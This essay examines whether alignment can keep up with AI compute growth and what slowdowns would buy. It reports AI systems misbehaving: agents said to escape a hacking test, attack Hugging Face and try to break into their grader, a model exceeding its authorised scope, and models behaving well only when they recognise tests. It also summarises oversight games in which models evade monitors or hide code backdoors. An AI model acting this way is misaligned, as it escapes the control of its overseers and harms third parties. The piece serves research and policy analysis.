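(4 × 10^22) / 10^16 = 4 million copies

as soon as training ended. The real number might be lower, since chips often spend more time waiting for data when they run a model than when they train one. Still, a developer could go from no such workers to millions within days, even if the model was only slightly better than the one before it.

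An alignment method can also fail suddenly while abilities grow steadily. Developers align current models partly by having people rate their answers. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When a model writes plans and programs that are too complicated for the raters to check, they reward answers that look good, whether or not they are. A company might notice this and have a year to replace the method, or it might not notice, because the answers would still look good.

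Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in intelligence but admitted that he had no precise calculation to support this. He relied more on the argument that a strategy designed for slow progress could fail catastrophically if a jump came, while people who had prepared for a jump would be no worse off if it never did. The first claim is persuasive, but the second overlooks what researchers lose if they prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Those who prepare for a sudden jump have to work largely from theory, and they may miss what they could have learned from the gradual improvement of real models. So far, progress has mostly followed measurable trends, which favours the gradual view for the range of compute that developers have already covered.

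### Learning from more capable models

Yudkowsky wrote that more computing power doesn't help with friendliness at all. This now looks too strong, because researchers can learn things from large models that they can't learn from small ones. Another reader of Soares gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Small networks trained on handwritten digits contain visual filters that nobody can make sense of, while deep networks trained on a large collection of photographs mostly contain filters that people can interpret. Someone who studied only the small networks might have concluded that interpretability was hopeless.

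More capable models also attract more people to the problem. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of Bostrom's reasoning, includes the claim that society will start to prepare seriously only once work on superintelligence is under way, so starting that work earlier gives society more time to prepare. Soares describes a similar view among capabilities researchers, who expect that once a misaligned AI exists, the best scientists will want to study it and companies will pay them well to do so.

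Soares doubts that much time will be left by then. Several groups are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time, rivals can steal what they don't discover, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

Faster growth in compute would bring models worth studying sooner, but it would leave alignment researchers less time to learn from them before dangerous models arrive. Suppose the first models worth studying need 10^29 FLOP of effective compute and the first dangerous ones need 10^35. Researchers then have about six years between the two at 10.7× annual growth, and about eleven at 3.6×. So even if researchers do need capable models, that is a good argument against stopping AI development too early but a poor one for speeding it up.

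More compute can also make alignment harder, as Bostrom's point about brute force suggests. In Kokotajlo's Crystal Nights and Amp(GPT-7), developers would use enormous amounts of compute to search for something that works instead of understanding how intelligence works. They could end up with a very capable system and almost no idea what goes on inside it or what it is trying to do.

In the discussion of Soares's argument, one participant thought a key quantity was the time between understanding the basic shape of general AI and building strong superintelligence. Another expected this time to be negative, because people would build superintelligence first. An evolved mind like those in Crystal Nights is the clearest example of building a mind before understanding it. Today's language models are an intermediate case, because developers understand the training process well and can examine the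 network, but they didn't design the abilities that training produces.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

If alignment turned out to be further behind than expected, governments and companies could hire thousands more researchers. Soares argues that this might not help, because some work has to happen in order. He illustrates this with an invented example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research:

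| Part of the work | Person-years | Shortest time, however many people help |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces that people can work on side by side | 900 | 5 years |
| Four long pieces, 25 years each | 100 | 25 years |

The larger part, 900 person-years of work, takes 180 people five years. The smaller part takes 25 years no matter how many researchers the field has. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes the larger part at once, because only 24 years remain for the smaller part.

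He expects such long pieces because of the history of mathematics and physics. Einstein needed years of concentrated work to develop general relativity, and Alexander Grothendieck needed years to rebuild algebraic geometry. Sometimes a whole generation learns a subject through slightly wrong concepts, and only their students have both the technical skill and the fresh perspective to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, nobody could fit them into five years, however important the field had become.

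Research that began in 2020 and took 25 years would finish in 2045. In the illustrative forecast, there is nearly an 80% chance that compute will have reached the required level by then, even at the slower growth rate of 3.6× a year. So if Soares's example is roughly right, alignment will probably come too late unless somebody slows AI development.

The 25-year figure is invented, though, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence. One critic noted that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually hard to speed up by adding people, whereas engineering can advance quickly, as it did in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet. Many engineers can help build and test a solution once researchers know what one would look like, but at present nobody does, even in principle.

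Researchers who disagree see alignment as a machine-learning problem like many others. A hundred teams can each try a method on today's models, see where it fails and try again, all at the same time. If these researchers are right, the field could speed up a great deal, because so few people have worked on it. One rough count from around 2023 put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. The slow progress up to then would also be weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

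The two sides might also have different goals. A theory of how to align any possible mind could easily take decades of sequential work, while tested techniques that keep the next few models safe might not take that long. The gradual view requires only the techniques, as long as each one keeps working until somebody finds the next. If progress came in a sudden jump, techniques tested only on weaker models might not be enough.

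### If AI does the research

Compute might help with alignment indirectly, by running AI systems that do alignment research. Carlsmith considers this very important, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. But he points out that the AI systems would also need time to do the research, so there would still be a deadline.

Gao worries that automation would preserve any lead that capabilities research had over alignment research. Suppose that at the present pace dangerous AI is five years away and adequate alignment methods are ten years away. After three years, AI takes over both kinds of research and makes them ten times as fast. The remaining two years of capabilities work then take about ten weeks, and the remaining seven years of alignment work take about eight months. To finish at the same time, alignment research would have to speed up 3.5 times as much as capabilities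 research. Bostrom made the general point with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything equally, which changes the dates but not the order of events.

Automation might well speed up capabilities less than alignment, because capabilities depend partly on building chips. If training compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute gains about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast but didn't speed up the growth in training compute, effective compute would gain about 5.3 orders of magnitude a year, about five times the old pace. In the example, dangerous AI would then take nearly five months instead of ten weeks. Alignment research would still finish too late, but by a few months, and companies could close that gap by assigning more of their AI researchers to alignment.

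Gao doubted both possibilities. Developers may rely on more hardware mainly because careful engineering is expensive, and cheap AI engineers would let them get much more out of the chips they have. He also thought that companies willing to move most of their research to alignment later would already be doing more alignment research. Several companies will probably automate research at about the same time, so those with most of the research capacity would all have to make that shift. Any that did would fall behind those that didn't, because better capabilities speed up further capabilities research more than alignment progress speeds up further alignment research. Gao said he wasn't very confident in this model.

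Automation is also the best answer to Soares's point about work that must happen in order. Hiring more people doesn't make any one of them think faster, but an AI can run faster than a person. At 50 times human speed, the figure in Greenblatt's example, 25 years of thinking would take six months. Hardware would still limit the speed of experiments, so this would help most with theory, which Soares expects to take longest.

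Handing alignment research to AI would work only if the AI were good enough to invent new concepts and people could trust what it produced. A misaligned AI could propose a method that looks convincing but doesn't work, and if the proposal were too complicated for people to check, they couldn't rely on the AI to tell them whether it was being honest. Researchers would therefore need some alignment methods before they handed over the rest of the problem. Their task would be smaller, because they would only have to align an AI researcher about as capable as they are rather than a superintelligence, but they would have to finish it sooner, by the time AI can take over the research.

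## Whether alignment keeps up, and what slower compute growth would buy

If AI takes over alignment research, somebody has to check its work, and the checker may be less capable than the AI. A common plan is to have a weaker, trusted model oversee a stronger one that is not yet trusted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would succeed as the capability gap between the two models grows.

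### When a weaker model oversees a stronger one

Language models played four games, each between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge listens to two debaters and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a harmful flaw in a program, which the guard then inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

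Each model got two Elo ratings (the system used in chess) for each game, one as guard and one as opponent. The guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For an overseen model 400 points ahead in general ability, they calculated these chances of successful oversight:

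| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the overseen model gets stronger. But guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did in every game except Backdoor Code. Even there, stronger opponents mainly wrote more working backdoors, which were no better hidden. Oversight would therefore get easier in three of the four games if the overseer and the overseen model improved together. The low figures come from letting the overseen model get far ahead of its overseer. A developer risks this if it trains a much stronger model before it has a trusted one of nearly the same ability.

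One way to oversee a much more able model is to work up to it in steps, with each newly trusted model overseeing the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply, and intermediate models help only when oversight is already fairly reliable at each step. Suppose guards and opponents both gain one rating point in the game for each point of general ability, and the final opponent is 400 points more able than the first guard. If the game favours guards enough to cancel that advantage, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time, two steps succeed 58% of the time (76% each), and three succeed 56%. If the game favours neither side, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

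These games are rough stand-ins for real oversight. The models were told to deceive or escape, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people. A real company would have many chances to catch a misbehaving model. Still, Engels and colleagues point out that US regulators require fewer than one fatal aircraft accident per 100,000 hours of flight, and a 52% success rate in the most favourable game is far less reliable than that.

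### How newer models behave

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. One reason for optimism is that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Another is that developers have been able to make mistakes with one model and correct them in the next.

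Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt says that basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many of them will start to fail once models are far more capable than people. The two groups disagree mainly about how far success with today's models will carry over to stronger ones.

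In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to break into the system grading them. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that the models were extremely focused on solving the test and concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers.

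The damage was small, but it would have been greater if the agents had been more capable. As agents become more capable, alignment has to improve just to keep the expected harm constant. A model that exceeds its instructions in one task out of a thousand is a nuisance if it can only write bad code, but a serious danger if it can take over other people's computers.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports both views. OpenAI caught the problem before release, as the optimists would expect, but it still had a problem of this kind two months after the attack.

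Tests like these will become less informative if models can recognise them, because a model may then behave well only during the test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests, and the main methods of checking alignment to get worse, as pretraining loss falls. This is an expert's forecast, and he gives no measurements to support it. If he is right, a falling rate of misbehaviour in tests could mean either that models are better aligned or that they are better at recognising tests.

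### AI that does alignment research

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated AI researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they were assigned. That is encouraging, but someone had already identified those failures, so the study doesn't show whether AI could find one that nobody had thought of. Reducing a known failure is also easier than showing that no serious failures remain.

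Pachocki expects AI to help significantly with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to use the full speed-up he thinks AI could bring to pretraining. He thinks a sudden run of advances in pretraining research, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027.

Pretraining research is easier to automate than alignment research because researchers can measure success with a single number, the loss. An AI can try thousands of ideas and keep those that lower it. Alignment researchers have no number they trust as much, and an AI that optimises a poor substitute may produce models that only look aligned. This is a good reason to doubt that automation will speed up alignment more than capabilities.

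### Deadlines that companies set themselves

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said it had struggled to get compute. This shows that a company can abandon such a plan long before its deadline, but the team lasted less than a year, so we can't tell whether four years would have been enough.

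The promise covered a fixed amount of compute, so it would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. A fifth of its 2023 compute would have been little more than 1% of what it had by the end of 2025.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a narrower target of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In September 2026, he still listed interpretability among the things that need more time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

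The newest deadlines are for procedures, not research results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have until the end of 2026 to set up their own safety-monitoring teams and appoint outside auditors. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Companies can easily meet such deadlines because they only need to hire people and write rules, but nobody can promise that the auditors will find every serious problem.

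Counting researchers has a similar weakness, because nobody knows whether alignment needs eight times as many researchers, 125 times as many, or one very good idea. Roughly 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety around 2023. If that number had doubled every year since, a generous assumption, it would have grown eightfold by 2026, while training compute growing 5× a year would have grown 125-fold. The field lost a researcher when Garriga-Alonso left his job, but the loss hardly matters if he is right that current methods will be enough.

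### A two-year freeze

Since nobody can measure how much alignment work remains, it makes sense to ask how much time a slowdown would add. Suppose governments froze the size of the largest training run for two years. At 5× a year, training compute would otherwise have grown 25-fold, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that fivefold annual growth would allow a model 100 times larger about every three years, which he thought ambitious but perhaps feasible. A traditional GPT generation is a 100-fold increase, or two orders of magnitude, so the freeze would forgo about 70% of one.

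Algorithms would keep improving, however. At 3× a year they would add about 0.95 orders of magnitude over the two years, so effective compute would still grow ninefold instead of 225-fold. If both trends then continued at their old rates, every later milestone would arrive late by

1.40 / (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 1.2 years

A two-year freeze would thus buy about 14 months. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

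| Assumption | Effective compute gained during the freeze (OOMs) | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving 3× a year | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Algorithms improve only 2× a year until the freeze ends | 0.60 | 18 months |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, and developers stockpile chips | 0.95 | 6 months |
| AI makes algorithms improve 10× a year before, during and after | 2.0 | 10 months |

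The 18-month case is plausible because some algorithmic gains seem to depend on larger training runs. Another objection to a freeze is that developers could stockpile chips while it lasted. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5× a year, it would be about six times larger when the freeze ended, and developers could immediately make their next run six times larger. They would recover more than half of the lost compute, and the jump would leave researchers little time to study models of intermediate ability. A freeze on making or installing AI chips would avoid this, but it would also affect everyone who uses those chips for ordinary work.

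Even a delay of about a year could noticeably reduce the risk that alignment methods come too late. In the illustrative deadline forecast with faster growth, methods ready at the start of 2030 had a 34% chance of being too late. Effective compute in that forecast grows 10.7× a year, including a factor of 3.6 from training compute. Freezing training compute for two years before 2030 would therefore forgo 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute, about a year's worth of growth, and lower the chance to about 22%.

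### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

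Freezing training compute alone would be a slow way to gain that time. If compute would otherwise grow 5× a year and algorithms keep improving 3× a year, a freeze would have to last about 20 months to add one year and about 40 months to add two. Slowing compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year would take nearly four years to add one year.

Amodei mainly wants to limit the use of AI to build better AI. If AI-assisted research is speeding up algorithmic progress, a limit on compute misses much of the problem. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who says that efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. This fits the public record, in which the best models kept improving quickly after Grok 4 although no higher compute figure was published.

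Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislating speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude would be enough once AI begins to improve itself, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

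The law Amodei wants would do much more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he has in mind. That total is an upper limit on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If effective compute grows 15× a year, stopping all progress for six weeks would forgo only about 0.14 orders of magnitude of growth, and Anthropic hasn't stopped its other work. Tech Trenches says outsiders can't check the delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates.

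### Caps on compute and limits on loss

Some proposed treaties would cap the compute of any single training run. A fixed cap weakens as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose a treaty allowed runs up to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a run at the cap five years later would achieve what now takes about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. To hold the most capable models at the same level, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. MIRI's median estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing result falls 16-fold a year, so preventing other developers from catching up with existing models could require even larger cuts.

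Pachocki's proposal avoids this problem by limiting pretraining loss (log-perplexity) along with other measurements. Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods, so applying the limit doesn't require estimating either. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could monitor them well enough, for example by finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later backed shared limits of this kind. They want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

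But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. There may not be much time to choose a limit. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70, and OpenAI has already used a model at 0.76. Reaching 0.70 would mean removing 38% of the remaining error if the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. In the scaling law for ordinary text, ten times more effective compute removes about a third of the remaining error. That would put 0.70 between 0.35 and 1.2 orders of magnitude away, or between about four months and a year if effective compute grows 15× a year. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's test uses computer code, which may follow a different law.

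A developer could also stay above the limit and still make a more capable model. Reasoning training doesn't lower pretraining loss, so the developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. Or it could train on less of the kind of text used in the test, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Pachocki recognises the first problem and wants other evaluations alongside loss. The second is more likely under a cap, because developers would benefit from a worse score.

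### Who else would slow down

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help develop tools to slow automated AI research if that becomes necessary. It does not ask the government to slow the research now. The Decoder found that the signers disagree about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the tools voluntarily first. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

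American companies can't agree among themselves to slow development without legal risk. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat such a promise between competitors as an illegal restriction of output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the companies would need government involvement and possibly a new law.

A company that slows down alone can only use up its existing lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If its rivals are three months behind, it can spend three months on safety before they catch up. National regulation could make all the companies in one country slow down together, but getting other countries to join is harder. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, though less so than about international agreements.

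ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. They keep up partly by learning from American companies, for instance by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that already work. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same.

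Slowing development is riskier than delaying releases. ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, since China is short of chips and each step up in capability takes many times more compute. A complete two-year freeze would be much harsher, because its 14-month delay would use up roughly all of the lead that ChinaTalk thinks the United States would have if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely. The United States would therefore need either China's agreement to the freeze or a willingness to give up its lead.

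China may have little reason to agree to a slowdown. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is narrowing the gap with the United States and building power plants much faster, so a slowdown now would lock in an American advantage that might otherwise disappear. Amodei's proposal also combines pacing with stricter limits on chip sales to China, so Beijing can more easily see the plan as an attempt to hold it back. Carlsmith warns that treating a rival's refusal as certain could help bring it about.

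### Using the time

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies must use the extra time to build preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with employee-level access, to check whether it keeps its promises. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that evaluators haven't received all the access they were promised, because companies want to protect trade secrets.

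The value of extra time depends on what alignment requires. If it needs 25 years of theoretical work that has to be done in order, as in Soares's example, a 14-month delay hardly matters. If researchers can fix each problem as it appears in a slightly stronger model, a freeze helps much more while it lasts. At 15× annual growth, effective compute increases tenfold in about ten months. With training compute frozen and algorithms improving 3× a year, the same increase takes about 25 months, so researchers have two and a half times as long to study one model before the next one arrives.
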